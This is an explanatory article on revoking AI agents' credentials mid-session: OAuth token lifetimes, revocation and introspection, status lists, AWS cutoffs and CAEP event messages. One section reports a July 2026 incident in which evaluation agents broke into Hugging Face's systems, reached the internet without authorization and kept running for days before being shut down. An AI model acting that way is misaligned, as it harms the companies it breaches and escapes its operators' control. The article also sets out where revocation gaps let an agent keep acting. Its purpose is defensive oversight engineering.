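# Continuous access evaluation and mid-session credential revocation for AI agents

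## Why an agent can keep acting after its access is withdrawn

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out through other software, such as by querying a database, filing a document, or sending a payment. Every service the agent uses requires a credential, usually a string of characters sent with each request, to prove that the agent has permission to do what it is asking for. Continuous access evaluation is the general name for methods that recheck such permission while its holder is still using it. Mid-session revocation means withdrawing or narrowing the permission before it expires.

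An agent often keeps acting for a while after someone cancels its access, because the service that decides who may act is usually separate from the service that performs the action, and the second rarely checks back with the first. In the same way, an employee whose account the company has just disabled may still be able to open their mail. But an agent can make several requests a second, while an employee clicks only a few times a minute. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for digital identity), describes agents' behavior as non-deterministic, so nobody can list beforehand what an agent will do in the time it has left.

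### The purchasing agent and its credentials

A company's purchasing department might use an agent that is allowed to read suppliers' invoices, write entries to the ledger and spend money. The agent makes two tool calls (requests to outside software) a second and passes some of its work to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts and instructs. The company wants to be able to stop the agent at any moment, or to revoke its permission to spend money while still letting it read invoices.

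The agent holds access tokens for the invoices and the ledger, and it presents one with each request to show what it may do. In Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, each token has exactly one subject (the user or agent in whose name it is issued) and one audience (the resource it is for), according to the company's documentation of its access rules, *Conditional Access for agent identities*. The agent therefore needs one token for the invoice store and another for the ledger. It also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. Without one, an overnight job could halt when its first access token expired.

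A supplier's portal may require an API key, a fixed string that the portal itself recognizes. Microsoft warns that an agent with an API key bypasses Entra ID's token issuance and every access policy the company has set there. Tools that run on the agent's own machine can raise a similar problem because they commonly get their credentials from the local environment. If the agent has a payment credential, such as a card number, the company may have to ask the bank or payment firm that honors it to cancel it.

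Withdrawing an agent's access takes separate steps with several parties. Disabling the agent in the company's directory stops its refresh token from working, but its API key still works, and its payment credential probably does too. Access tokens have to be considered separately.

### One tool call, from token to acceptance

The access tokens come from OAuth, a family of standards that separates two roles. The authorization server issues tokens and can refuse to renew them. The resource server holds the data or performs the action, and accepts or refuses each token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which South considers the leading standard for connecting language models to tools, separates the same two roles. Authorization is optional in MCP. When an implementation supports it over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) treats the agent's software as an OAuth client and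 each protected tool server as a resource server.

Suppose that the agent wants to read an invoice and has no token yet.

1. The client sends the request without a token. The invoice server refuses it with the status code 401 and tells the client where to look up the right authorization server.
2. The client asks that authorization server for a token and names the invoice server as the audience. A user signs in and approves, if there is a user. The authorization server applies the company's rules, which in Microsoft's system can take in the user's location, the device and the risk of the sign-in.
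3. The authorization server issues an access token and, at its own discretion, a refresh token.
4. The client repeats the request with the access token attached.
5. The invoice server checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, that it names this server as its audience, and that it covers this kind of request. It returns the invoice.

For the next invoice, half a second later, only the last two steps take place. MCP requires the client to attach the token to every request and the server to validate it, but this checks only the token. The decision in step 2 is not revisited until the client requests another token, which according to Microsoft typically happens when the old one expires or a critical event forces a new request. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, a post that accompanies a white paper by the security firm ERNW, gives the usual lifetime of these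 tokens as 60 to 90 minutes, so the purchasing agent can make 7,200 to 10,800 calls based on one decision.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that each tool call should be authorized separately, by checking whether this action, for this person and within this task, is still permitted, instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start. Checking every access at the point of use is an old principle in computer security, known as complete mediation. However, the paper is a literature review, and it lists run-time enforcement among the problems that remain open. Checking every call also adds overhead. According to Insinuator, Microsoft says it doesn't let resource servers look up a token's status because an extra round trip for every call would add too much overhead and would not scale.

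### What a resource server can know about a token

The information available to the invoice server depends on the type of token. A self-contained token is a signed document, usually in the JSON Web Token format, that contains its permissions and expiry time. The resource server can verify the signature with the authorization server's public key and read the contents without contacting any other server.

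An opaque token is a string with no readable content. To find out what it permits, the resource server has to send it to the authorization server and wait for a response, a procedure called introspection.

When an administrator revokes a token, the authorization server records the revocation. A resource server that checks opaque tokens by introspection will find out at its next check, but one that reads self-contained tokens doesn't query the authorization server and so misses the change. Insinuator describes an administrator who suspects an attack, disables a user's account in Entra ID and revokes the refresh tokens. An access token the attacker already holds can still work for up to 90 minutes, although Microsoft has since shortened the delay for some of its own services by notifying them of such changes. Introspection can also leave a gap, because a resource server that caches the response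 for a minute can keep accepting a revoked token during that minute.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether the request is allowed. After a revocation, the purchasing agent's token is still authentic and its signature still verifies, but the authority it represents has been withdrawn, and nothing in the token shows this.

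### Sessions, scopes and the name on the token

"Session" can mean the period for which a user counts as signed in, the state that two programs keep about their connection, or the agent's entire run. Ending one of these does not end the others. MCP's release of July 28, 2026 removed sessions from the protocol and made each request self-contained, so that any copy of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An operator who wants to stop the purchasing agent therefore has no protocol session to close and must act on the tokens, the agent's process, or something that sits between the agent and its tools. The release makes the last option easier because requests over HTTP now carry the tool's name in a header. A gateway can read that header and refuse, for example, every call to the payment tool, whatever the token permits.

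A scope is a named permission inside a token, such as reading invoices or writing to the ledger. Scopes let a company narrow an agent's access without cutting it off, but the change has to be made at both the ledger server and the authorization server. If the ledger server starts to require a scope that the agent's token lacks, it responds with status code 403 and names the missing scope. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a client that acts for a user should then request a new token from the authorization server that combines its earlier scopes with the missing one. An agent that follows the specification will therefore request the permission that the company has just removed, and the narrowing holds only if the authorization server refuses. It is also a mistake to narrow the grant only at the authorization server, because the agent still holds the earlier, wider token.

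Tokens also differ in whose identity they carry. In Microsoft's scheme, an agent can act on behalf of a signed-in user, who is then the subject of the token. It can also act under its own identity, as an agent that writes a scheduled daily report would. A few agents have their own user accounts, with a mailbox and team membership.

Whether an agent acts on behalf of a user or under its own identity determines what an administrator has to disable. If the purchasing agent acts on behalf of the purchasing manager, the manager's access policies apply, and a policy assigned to the agent's identity does not govern the token. Disabling the manager's account would stop the agent's renewals, but it would also stop the manager from working. If the agent acts under its own identity, the company can block it without affecting the manager's access. Blocking is then the only response available under the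 policy, since no person is present to pass a further check. For agents with user accounts, a policy can currently target only the whole group, not individual agents.

South objects to agents that act indistinguishably from their users, mainly on grounds of accountability, and proposes delegated authority, in which the agent proves what the user has allowed it to do and remains identifiable as a separate party. This also allows the agent's access to be revoked without revoking the user's. Revocation still requires an inventory of tokens, because South expects agents to alternate between acting for someone and acting independently. The purchasing agent may well hold both kinds of token at once, and its sub-agent may hold others derived from them.

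### Five stages between a problem and its end

The enforcement point, which may be the resource server or a gateway in front of it, allows or refuses each request. Five things have to happen between when something goes wrong and when it stops having consequences.

| Stage | It ends when | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detecting | a person or a monitor notices the problem | a clerk sees payments to an unknown supplier |
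| 2. Deciding | a person or a rule settles which right must go | the finance director withdraws spending and leaves reading |
| 3. Telling | the enforcement points have the news | the payment server learns of the decision |
| 4. Refusing | the agent's next request fails because of it | the next payment call comes back with an error |
| 5. Settling | work already accepted has finished, or someone has stopped or reversed it | an order from a minute earlier ships, or the supplier cancels it |

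Revocation latency is the time from the decision to withdraw a right to the first request refused because of it. It covers only the third and fourth stages. If the tokens are self-contained and no other channel exists, the third stage never happens, and the token's expiry takes its place. Each right has its own latency at each enforcement point. If the ledger refuses the agent after ten seconds and the payment server after five minutes, the ten-second figure does not measure how long the agent could still make payments.

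Exposure is the number of actions accepted after the decision. It covers the same two stages as latency but counts actions instead of time. For an agent that makes calls at a steady rate, exposure is roughly that rate multiplied by the latency, so two calls a second and a latency of one minute give about 120 actions. An idle agent can have a long latency and zero exposure, because if it makes no requests for an hour, none can be refused in that time.

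Neither exposure nor latency properly accounts for the fifth stage. If the server accepts a payment just before the decision and the bank carries it out that evening, the payment doesn't add to either measure. Both also leave out the first two stages, which can be far longer than the rest.

### How long detection can take: July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13. On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, eight days after the compromise began, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure prompted the company's response. OpenAI found the link between the agents and Hugging Face on July 20.

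The agents lost access to Hugging Face nearly a week before their operator knew they had been there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and had revoked and replaced the affected credentials. The company did not yet know whose model was behind the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came on July 13 at 14:14 UTC, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

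On OpenAI's side, access ended in stages. According to OpenAI, responders began stopping the active evaluation runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19, five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20 they initially blocked all outbound network access from workloads in the research environment. By July 23 OpenAI had recorded all workloads of the model family chiefly responsible as shut down, but it then found one more and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI could not cancel some of the credentials itself. On July 20 it contacted Hugging Face about the ones it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

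OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had already seen an agent reach the internet in late May when it should not have, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the extent of the agents' unauthorized communication. Detection here is complete only when the news reaches someone who can act on it.

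Eight days at two calls a second is about 1.4 million calls. Faster token revocation would not have prevented any of them, because nobody at OpenAI had yet decided to revoke anything. The purchasing agent is easier to monitor because it uses credentials the company gave it, on systems whose logs the company can read. A clerk who reconciles payments every morning might catch a bad one within a day, but even a day is 16 times as long as the 90 minutes that a revoked user's access token can keep working in Entra ID.

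## Short-lived tokens and OAuth revocation

A company can withdraw an agent's access by refusing to renew its access token and letting the current one expire. This works even with resource servers that don't support revocation, because they check a token's expiry time anyway. The drawback is that the agent keeps its access until the token expires, so the delay depends on the token's lifetime.

### Expiry as a form of revocation

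Suppose a token is valid for a time L and the agent gets a new one as soon as the old one expires. If the decision to withdraw access comes at a random moment, the time left on the token is equally likely to be anything from zero to L. Revocation latency is therefore at most L, and L/2 on average. With a lifetime of one hour, which Microsoft gives as its default, the average latency is half an hour. An agent that makes two calls a second would make 3,600 calls in that half hour, or one for every second of the token's lifetime.

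Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals. If N agents hold one token each, the authorization server receives N/L renewal requests a second.

| Token lifetime | Longest latency | Average latency | Average exposure per agent | Renewals a second for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 3,600 calls | 2.8 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 300 calls | 33 |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 30 calls | 333 |

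In every row, the average exposure multiplied by the renewal rate is about 10,000, so halving the exposure doubles the load. The purchasing agent needs separate tokens for the invoice store and the ledger, which doubles its share of the load, and a sub-agent with its own tokens adds more. A few hundred requests a second is a moderate load for a web service, but for each renewal the authorization server must check the refresh token, apply the company's access rules and sign a new token. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, name this extra burden on the issuer as the drawback of short-lived tokens.

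An agent that waits until its token has expired risks a failed call, so its software may renew early. If it renews halfway through the lifetime L, its token always has at least L/2 left. The average revocation latency then rises from L/2 to 3L/4, and the renewal load doubles. An attacker who controls the client could renew constantly and keep the latency close to L, so L is the safer figure for planning.

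### Telling the authorization server

OAuth also has a standard request for cancelling a token early, defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), which is usually cited as RFC 7009.

1. The client sends the token to a special address at the authorization server, the revocation endpoint, and identifies itself.
2. The authorization server checks the client's credentials, if it has any, and checks that it issued the token to this client. Otherwise it refuses the request.
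3. The authorization server invalidates the token. This should take effect at once, although where several servers are involved, some may get the news later than others.
4. The authorization server may also invalidate related tokens. When a client revokes a refresh token, the server should cancel the access tokens that came from the same grant, if it supports revoking access tokens at all. When a client revokes an access token, the server may leave the refresh token working.
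5. The server replies with status code 200.

To stop an agent, an operator should revoke its refresh token. If the operator revokes only the access token, the agent may be able to use the refresh token to get another one moments later.

A 200 response to a revocation request does not prove that the request revoked a valid token. The authorization server also returns 200 if the token was already invalid, because the client has nothing left to do. If the server returns 503, the client must assume the token still exists and try again later.

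Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote RFC 7009 for cleanup, such as when a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and they state that it isn't meant as a defense against token theft. The client that holds the token must send the revocation request. If the company runs the purchasing agent's software itself, it can build a stop button that sends this request. It can't use RFC 7009 to cancel a token that the authorization server issued to somebody else's client.

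Neither the client nor the authorization server tells the resource server about the revocation. Suppose the agent's ledger token is self-contained and valid from 9:00 to 10:00. At 9:10 the client revokes both the refresh token and the ledger token, and the authorization server replies with HTTP 200. Half a second later the agent sends another ledger entry with the same token. The token still passes all of the ledger server's local checks, so the server writes the entry. At two calls per second, the server can accept another 6,000 calls in the remaining 50 minutes.

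RFC 7009 forbids a client to use a token after a 200 response to a revocation request, but this works only if the software the company is trying to stop follows the rule. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest either a separate channel between the authorization server and the resource server, for which no standard existed in 2013, or short-lived access tokens. Entra ID has no RFC 7009 endpoint, and Insinuator points out that adding one would not close the gap.

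*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a newer proposal, lets parties other than the client request revocation. A security monitoring tool, or the identity provider through which a user signs in, can send the request to an authorization server. For example, if the purchasing manager signs in to a supplier's portal with a company account, the company could tell the portal's authorization server to revoke every token it had issued in the manager's name. The request identifies the user, for instance by email address, and the sender must authenticate itself, preferably with a signed token valid for about five minutes.

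The authorization server must then revoke all of the user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but Parecki leaves this optional because it may be technically impossible for self-contained tokens. A 204 response from the server means that revocation has begun. The server can send this response without invalidating any access tokens, and the draft places no requirements on resource servers.

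If both sides support event messages, a caller that needs confirmation can arrange to receive one when the authorization server has finished the revocation. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) argue in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that this message covers only the issuer's side. It doesn't establish that every gateway in front of an agent's tools has started to refuse the agent.

Global Token Revocation doesn't fit agents well because it acts on a user, and Parecki expects the user to be logged out on every device. It therefore has the same drawback as disabling the purchasing manager's account, although here the manager can get back to work by signing in again. For an agent that acts under its own identity, the draft doesn't specify what should replace a new sign-in. The draft was also an individual submission that the IETF, which is responsible for OAuth's standards, had not endorsed. Version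 06 dates from February 2026 and expired in late August without a successor.

### Letting the resource server check

The resource server still has to be informed of the revocation. One way is introspection, the status query that opaque tokens require. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines it. The resource server authenticates itself to the authorization server, which checks whether the token has expired or been revoked, whether its signature is valid, and whether this resource server may accept it. The authorization server then replies that the token is active or inactive. It can add details such as the scopes and expiry time for an active token, but it should give no reason for an inactive one. The ledger server can therefore refuse an agent whose token is inactive, but it can't report to the agent's operator whether an administrator revoked the token or it expired.

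A resource server can also introspect self-contained tokens, even though it could validate them locally. Revocation under RFC 7009 then works on self-contained tokens too, but only at resource servers that introspect them. If the ledger server introspects a revoked token and the invoice server doesn't, the agent loses access to the ledger but can still read invoices.

With 10,000 agents each making two calls a second, checking every call means 20,000 queries a second, about 7,200 times the renewal load of hourly tokens. Caching the responses, which Richer allows, reduces this load but delays revocation. If a resource server keeps each response for 30 seconds, it sends 333 queries a second, and revocation takes effect within 30 seconds. A 30-second token gives the same load and delay, but with caching the client can keep an hour-long token and each resource server can choose its own delay.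 The ledger server might reuse a response for a minute while the payment server checks every call.

Microsoft considers a round trip for every call too much overhead. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, reach the opposite conclusion for agents. They argue that a token is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke if its receiver checks it entirely offline, and that the extra delay of an online check is acceptable in most cases because network access is available nearly everywhere. Neither side supports its judgment with measurements. A check of a few dozen milliseconds would add little to the several seconds an agent waits for a language model to choose its next action, so the load on the authorization server seems the more serious objection.

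Looker and colleagues avoid most of that load with a status list, a published table in which each token has its own entry.

1. When the issuer creates a token, it assigns the token a position in a list and writes the position and the list's web address into the token.
2. The issuer publishes the list with a signature. Each entry takes one or more bits, and its value means valid, invalid or, if the issuer allows for it, suspended.
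3. The resource server checks the token in the usual way, then fetches the list or takes a stored copy, checks the list's own signature and expiry time, and reads the entry for this token.
4. To revoke a token, the issuer changes its entry and publishes a new list.

One copy of the list serves every agent. At one bit each, 10,000 tokens take 1,250 bytes before compression. If 20 resource servers fetch the list once a minute, the issuer answers one request every three seconds, however many calls the agents make. The issuer can't see from these requests which token a resource server is checking. The company can pause an agent by marking its entry as suspended while someone investigates, then reinstate it afterwards. But each entry applies to a whole token, so a list can't remove write permission and leave read permission.

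The latency depends on how long the resource server keeps its copy of the list. Suppose the issuer publishes a new list every five minutes and revokes the agent's token just after publishing one. A resource server that fetches that list just before the next one appears, then keeps it for five minutes, will accept the token for almost ten minutes. Looker and colleagues recommend counting a copy's lifetime from when the resource server fetched it, because this spreads out the requests. For critical uses, they describe counting from when the issuer created the list instead, which would reduce the longest latency in this example to a little over five minutes.

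Status lists require more of resource servers than the other methods do. A resource server has to read the extra field in the token, and if its software ignores that field, it will accept the token until it expires. According to Insinuator, an earlier draft for a list of revoked OAuth tokens expired without adoption. Version 21 of the status list draft, dated June 2026, has been approved and is in the RFC Editor's queue, the last step before publication as a standard.

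### Refusing every credential issued before a given time

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives programs temporary credentials that last one hour by default and up to 12 hours if customers extend them. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke these credentials before they expire. But AWS looks up a credential's permissions at every request, so an administrator can remove all of them while the credential is still valid.

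AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains how to revoke credentials for a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on for a session. The administrator adds a rule that denies every action on every resource to credentials issued before a chosen time, such as the present. If an agent is using an older credential, its next request fails even though the credential is genuine and hasn't expired. Credentials issued after the cutoff work normally.

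The administrator doesn't need to know which credentials exist, and the rule also blocks copies that an attacker has made. However, it affects everyone who uses the role, and legitimate users have to start new sessions. Some of them may not understand why their requests fail, because AWS's command-line tool keeps a credential until it expires. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes narrower rules that deny a single session without affecting others on the same role.

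The cutoff doesn't affect long-term keys, because requests signed with them carry no token issue time. It also doesn't stop the agent from starting a new session, which would pass the rule because its issue time is later. The administrator has to block new sessions separately, and the order of the two steps can matter. For people who sign in through AWS's IAM Identity Center, AWS's *Revoke user access* warns that an administrator who disables the user first can't stop the running session from the console without re-enabling the user. In that procedure, AWS also advises leaving the denial in place for at least 12 hours. If an administrator lifts it sooner, a session that is still active regains its permissions.

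A company could use the same idea for its own self-contained tokens, which commonly record when they were issued. The ledger server would store one cutoff time for each agent and refuse any token issued before it. This takes much less storage than a list of tokens, but the company still has to deliver each new cutoff to every resource server. AWS customers don't have to do this because AWS runs both the service that issues the credentials and the services that accept them.

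### When nobody can check the token's status

A resource server that relies on introspection or a status list must either accept tokens unchecked (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed) when it can't reach the authorization server or the list. Failing open suspends revocation during an outage, and an attacker who can overload the status service can cause this deliberately. Failing closed blocks every agent during the outage, including those whose access nobody meant to revoke.

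Richer sets no rule for an introspection endpoint that doesn't respond, so whoever builds the resource server decides what happens. Looker and colleagues recommend failing closed, which means the resource server should reject the token if any part of the status check fails. Storing a copy of the status list reduces the disruption somewhat. Each list can specify a time after which a resource server should look for a newer copy and a later time after which it must not use the old one. If those are five minutes and one hour, the resource server could use its old copy through an outage of most of an hour, but during that outage a revocation could take up to an hour to take effect. Liu and colleagues warn against judging a method only by the calls it denies after a revocation, because a gateway that fails closed does well by that measure while also rejecting legitimate agents.

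Web browsers have had the same problem for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed document that a browser can check locally, much like a self-contained token. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which is close to introspection, a browser could ask the certificate authority that issued the certificate whether it had since been revoked, and did so whenever it set up an encrypted connection. heise's *Schedule published* reports that the servers answering these requests had a reputation for being overloaded and unstable. The requests also showed certificate authorities which sites people were visiting.

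Browsers generally failed open, meaning they connected anyway when the check failed, as the security researcher Scott Helme describes. This protects users from an overloaded server but not from an attacker on the network, who can block the check. A certificate setting called Must-Staple let browsers fail closed. It required the website to supply a recent OCSP response, and a browser that enforced the setting would refuse the connection without one. Helme writes that Must-Staple never became popular because a site's availability would have depended on a server its owner did not control.

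Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, concluded that OCSP was no longer making anyone safer. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues free certificates, could by then publish lists of revoked certificates instead, and it thought the considerable resources OCSP took up were better spent elsewhere. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* set August 6, 2025 as the date for shutting down its OCSP servers. According to daily.dev's summary of the closing notice, the servers had handled 340 billion requests a month at their peak (about 130,000 a second). Let's Encrypt could reassure people whose software still made OCSP checks that most such software fails open, meaning that it accepts a certificate if the check gets no response. This is why the shutdown caused little trouble, and also why the checks had given little protection.

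The web certificate industry has also begun to rely more on expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in steps from 398 days to 47 by March 2029.

Agents' tokens can still be checked online. Billions of browsers were querying servers run by organizations they had no contract with, whereas the ledger server and its authorization server may well belong to the same company. That company can pay for a reliable status service, and it has no reason to hide its own agents' requests from itself. It can also choose whether to fail open or closed for each type of action. During a ten-minute outage, the payment server could fail closed, so that some suppliers get their money ten minutes late. The invoice server could fail open, risking only that a revoked agent reads a few more invoices.

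### How short a token's life should be

Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes for its own services and gave them up. According to its documentation, they made the services less pleasant and less reliable to use "without eliminating risks". Microsoft gives no figures, but the finding is plausible.

Short token lifetimes reduce reliability because an agent that cannot renew its token always loses access when it expires. If the authorization server is down for ten minutes and clients renew at the last moment, about one in six agents with hour-long tokens loses access during the outage. With five-minute tokens, every agent loses access within the first five minutes, and they all request new tokens at once when the server returns. A five-minute token also still lets the purchasing agent make up to 600 calls after the decision to stop it, and a single call is enough for a bad payment. Microsoft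 eventually chose longer lifetimes instead, allowing tokens to last up to 28 hours where both the client and the service can handle revocation notices.

The first argument for five-minute agent tokens is that agents make requests much faster than people. A person who makes four requests a minute with an hour-long token has an average exposure of 120 requests. An agent that makes two requests a second reaches the same average with a two-minute token, so even a five-minute token leaves it with more exposure than the person has. Part of Microsoft's objection also applies less to agents, because they renew their tokens in the background without making a user wait. Subramanian and Sengupta assume short validity in their design for agents partly because a long-lived token is worth more to an attacker who extracts it. Expiry is also the only one of these methods that requires no changes to the resource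 server, which matters if the server belongs to a supplier.

Outages remain the main argument against five-minute tokens. An agent that renews its token every two and a half minutes can get through an outage of that length. Renewing early raises the average delay before a revocation takes effect from two and a half minutes to three minutes and 45 seconds, and for 10,000 agents it takes 67 renewals a second instead of 33. A company whose authorization server is rarely down for longer than two and a half minutes has good reason to use five-minute tokens for writing to the ledger, and it could keep hourly tokens for reading invoices. For spending, five minutes is still too long to rely on expiry alone, and limiting the number of payments a credential can make would restrict the damage more directly.

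## Event messages between services: Shared Signals and CAEP

With introspection and status lists, the resource server has to check whether a token is still valid. Alternatively, the service that revokes the token could notify every resource server immediately. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) provides a standard channel for these notifications, which Lodderstedt and colleagues still lacked in 2013. It defines how a transmitter sends messages about security changes to a receiver. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the messages about sessions, credentials and risk that are sent over SSF.

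Event messages create much less traffic than status checks, because their number depends on how often something changes rather than how often agents make calls. If a company revokes ten agents a day and has 20 resource servers, its transmitter sends 200 messages a day. With event messages, a company can keep hour-long tokens and still cut an agent off within seconds, as long as the message arrives and the resource server acts on it.

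Google proposed CAEP in a blog post in February 2019. According to Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, tens of companies worked on the specifications for more than six years. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page dates their final approval to September 2, 2025. RISC, a third specification approved that day, covers account changes, such as a provider disabling a hijacked account. In its announcement, the OpenID Foundation (2025) described the problem in terms of people, whose sessions often last days or weeks. A service that relied on another company's sign-in had no way to get security updates after the login.

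### How a receiver opens a stream

*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how a service such as the ledger server can receive events from the company's identity provider.

1. The ledger server fetches the identity provider's configuration document, which gives the addresses of its signing keys and of the endpoints for managing streams.
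2. The ledger server asks for a new stream. It lists the event types it wants and chooses between push and poll.
3. The identity provider replies with an identifier for the stream and a list of the event types it will send. This list may be shorter than the one the ledger server asked for.
4. Depending on the identity provider's settings, the stream covers every relevant subject (the user, device, application or session that an event is about) or only the subjects that the ledger server adds.
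5. When something changes, the identity provider writes and signs a security event token. With push, it sends the token to an address at the ledger server. With poll, it keeps the token until the ledger server collects it.
6. The ledger server checks the signature, the issuer and the audience, and decides what to do.

Security event tokens and many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, so a server that doesn't validate them carefully could accept one kind as the other. To prevent this, Tulshibagwale and colleagues require event tokens to have a type label in the header and no expiry time.

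Polling adds a delay. If the ledger server polls once a minute, the purchasing agent can make up to 120 more calls after the identity provider writes the event. The identity provider can avoid this by holding each poll open until it has something to send. Push has no such delay, but the identity provider must be able to reach the ledger server over the network.

A stream that carries only revocations may be silent for weeks, so the receiver can't tell from silence alone whether the stream is broken. To check, it can request a verification event, a test message that repeats a string the receiver has chosen. The transmitter's reply to the request shows only that it has sent the test message or will send it at some point, so the receiver has to wait for the message to arrive. If the ledger server runs this test every five minutes, a stream can be broken for about five minutes before the server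 detects it.

The transmitter can also stop a stream, but it has to announce this on the stream first. If it pauses the stream, it should keep new events for later, although it may drop some. If it disables the stream, it keeps none. The transmitter may also set an inactivity timeout, and a push stream can time out even while the receiver is accepting events, because that doesn't count as activity. To prevent this, the receiver has to call one of the stream's management endpoints, for example by regularly requesting verification.

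A resource server that relies on events alone fails open, because it accepts any unexpired token for which it has received no event. To fail closed, it would have to treat an overdue verification event as an outage, and then refuse requests or switch to introspection. If the message about the purchasing agent is lost, the agent keeps access to the ledger only until its token expires, just as it would without event messages.

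### The eight event types in CAEP 1.0

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event. An agent can be the subject of an event, since the abstract includes "human or robotic users", but most of the examples are about people and their devices.

| Event type | What it reports | Possible case for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| session-revoked | a session no longer counts as valid | an administrator stops tonight's run |
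| token-claims-change | a value in a token has changed | the agent's role becomes read-only |
| credential-change | someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential | an administrator revokes the agent's certificate |
| assurance-level-change | the user has signed in by a stronger or weaker method | the purchasing manager, for whom the agent acts, signs in with a security key |
| device-compliance-change | a device has started or stopped meeting the company's rules | the machine that runs the agent misses a security update |
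| session-established | a service has opened a new session | a supplier's portal reports that the agent has signed in |
| session-presented | a service has seen a session in use | the portal reports the agent's session at 3 a.m. |
| risk-level-change | the assessed risk is now low, medium or high | a monitor rates the agent as high risk after odd payments |

The service that an agent uses can send session-established and session-presented events to the identity provider, the opposite direction from a revocation. The company can use these events to build an inventory of live sessions, which it needs in order to know what to revoke.

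### An event and its two timestamps

This session-revoked event concerns one run of the purchasing agent. Plain names replace the web addresses a real event would contain, and the two times come from Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's examples.

```json
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
  "aud": "ledger-server",
  "jti": "event-0001",
  "iat": 1615305159,
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "purchasing-run-42" },
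  "events": {
    "session-revoked": { "event_timestamp": 1615304991 }
  }
}
```

The `sub_id` field identifies the subject. `event_timestamp` is when the revocation took place, and `iat` is when the identity provider issued the message. Both count seconds from the start of 1970, and here they correspond to 15:49:51 and 15:52:39 UTC on March 9, 2021. The purchasing agent could make 336 calls in the 168 seconds between them. These figures are only illustrative, and the same two times appear in examples of all eight event types.

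The gap between the two times measures how long the transmitter took to issue a message after the change. This is only one part of revocation latency. If the finance director decided at 15:40 to stop the agent, the gap excludes the ten minutes between that decision and the revocation. It also excludes the time the message took to arrive and the time the ledger server took to act on it. With a poll once a minute, the ledger server might not read the event until 228 seconds after the revocation. The event time is optional, and without it the receiver can't calculate the gap.

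To find the full latency, the company has to compare the time of the decision with the time of the first refused request in each server's log. An optional field called `txn` makes this easier by identifying the underlying cause of an event. A transmitter may repeat the same value in every event with that cause, and an administrator can then find one revocation in the logs of the ledger, invoice and payment servers.

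### Session-revoked: ending an agent's session

A session-revoked event has no required details, so its subject determines which sessions it applies to. A subject can combine several identifiers, in which case the event applies to every session that matches all of them. An event that names only the purchasing manager ends all of the manager's sessions, including any in which the agent acts for the manager. If the event also names the agent's application, it should end only the agent's sessions on the manager's behalf. Adding a session identifier limits the event to a single run.

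This works only if the receiver can process these identifiers. Tulshibagwale and colleagues ask receivers to make a best effort to process every part of a subject. A ledger server that ignores the application identifier could therefore log the manager out along with the agent. The transmitter can prevent this by marking the application identifier as critical, but a receiver that can't process a critical identifier must discard the whole event, so the agent keeps its access.

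A ledger server that checks only self-contained tokens may have no session to end, so it has to turn the event into a cutoff like the one AWS uses and refuse any token the agent received before the event time. It can delete the cutoff once the older tokens have expired. If the event names a session, the server can identify which tokens to refuse only if the agent's tokens contain the same session identifier. The authorization server also has to stop renewing the agent's tokens.

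### Token-claims-change: altering a token's permissions

A claim is a named value in a token, such as a role. A token-claims-change event identifies a token and gives the new value of one or more of its claims. In Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's main example, the role becomes "ro-admin", which they don't define but presumably means a read-only administrator. In another example, `trusted_network` changes to false after a user leaves the company's network.

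This CAEP event comes closest to withdrawing the purchasing agent's permission to spend while still letting it read invoices. The event doesn't change the signed token the agent holds, so the resource server has to store the new value and apply it in place of the old one each time the agent presents the token, until the token expires.

The examples that name a single token use tokens that identify the signed-in user to a service, not the access tokens that an agent presents with each call. The format also works for a self-contained access token that has an identifier. But the purchasing agent has one token for the invoices and another for the ledger, and it replaces both as they expire. An event that names one token doesn't affect the other or the replacement, so the company would have to send an event for each live token, and the authorization server would have to write the reduced role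 into every later one.

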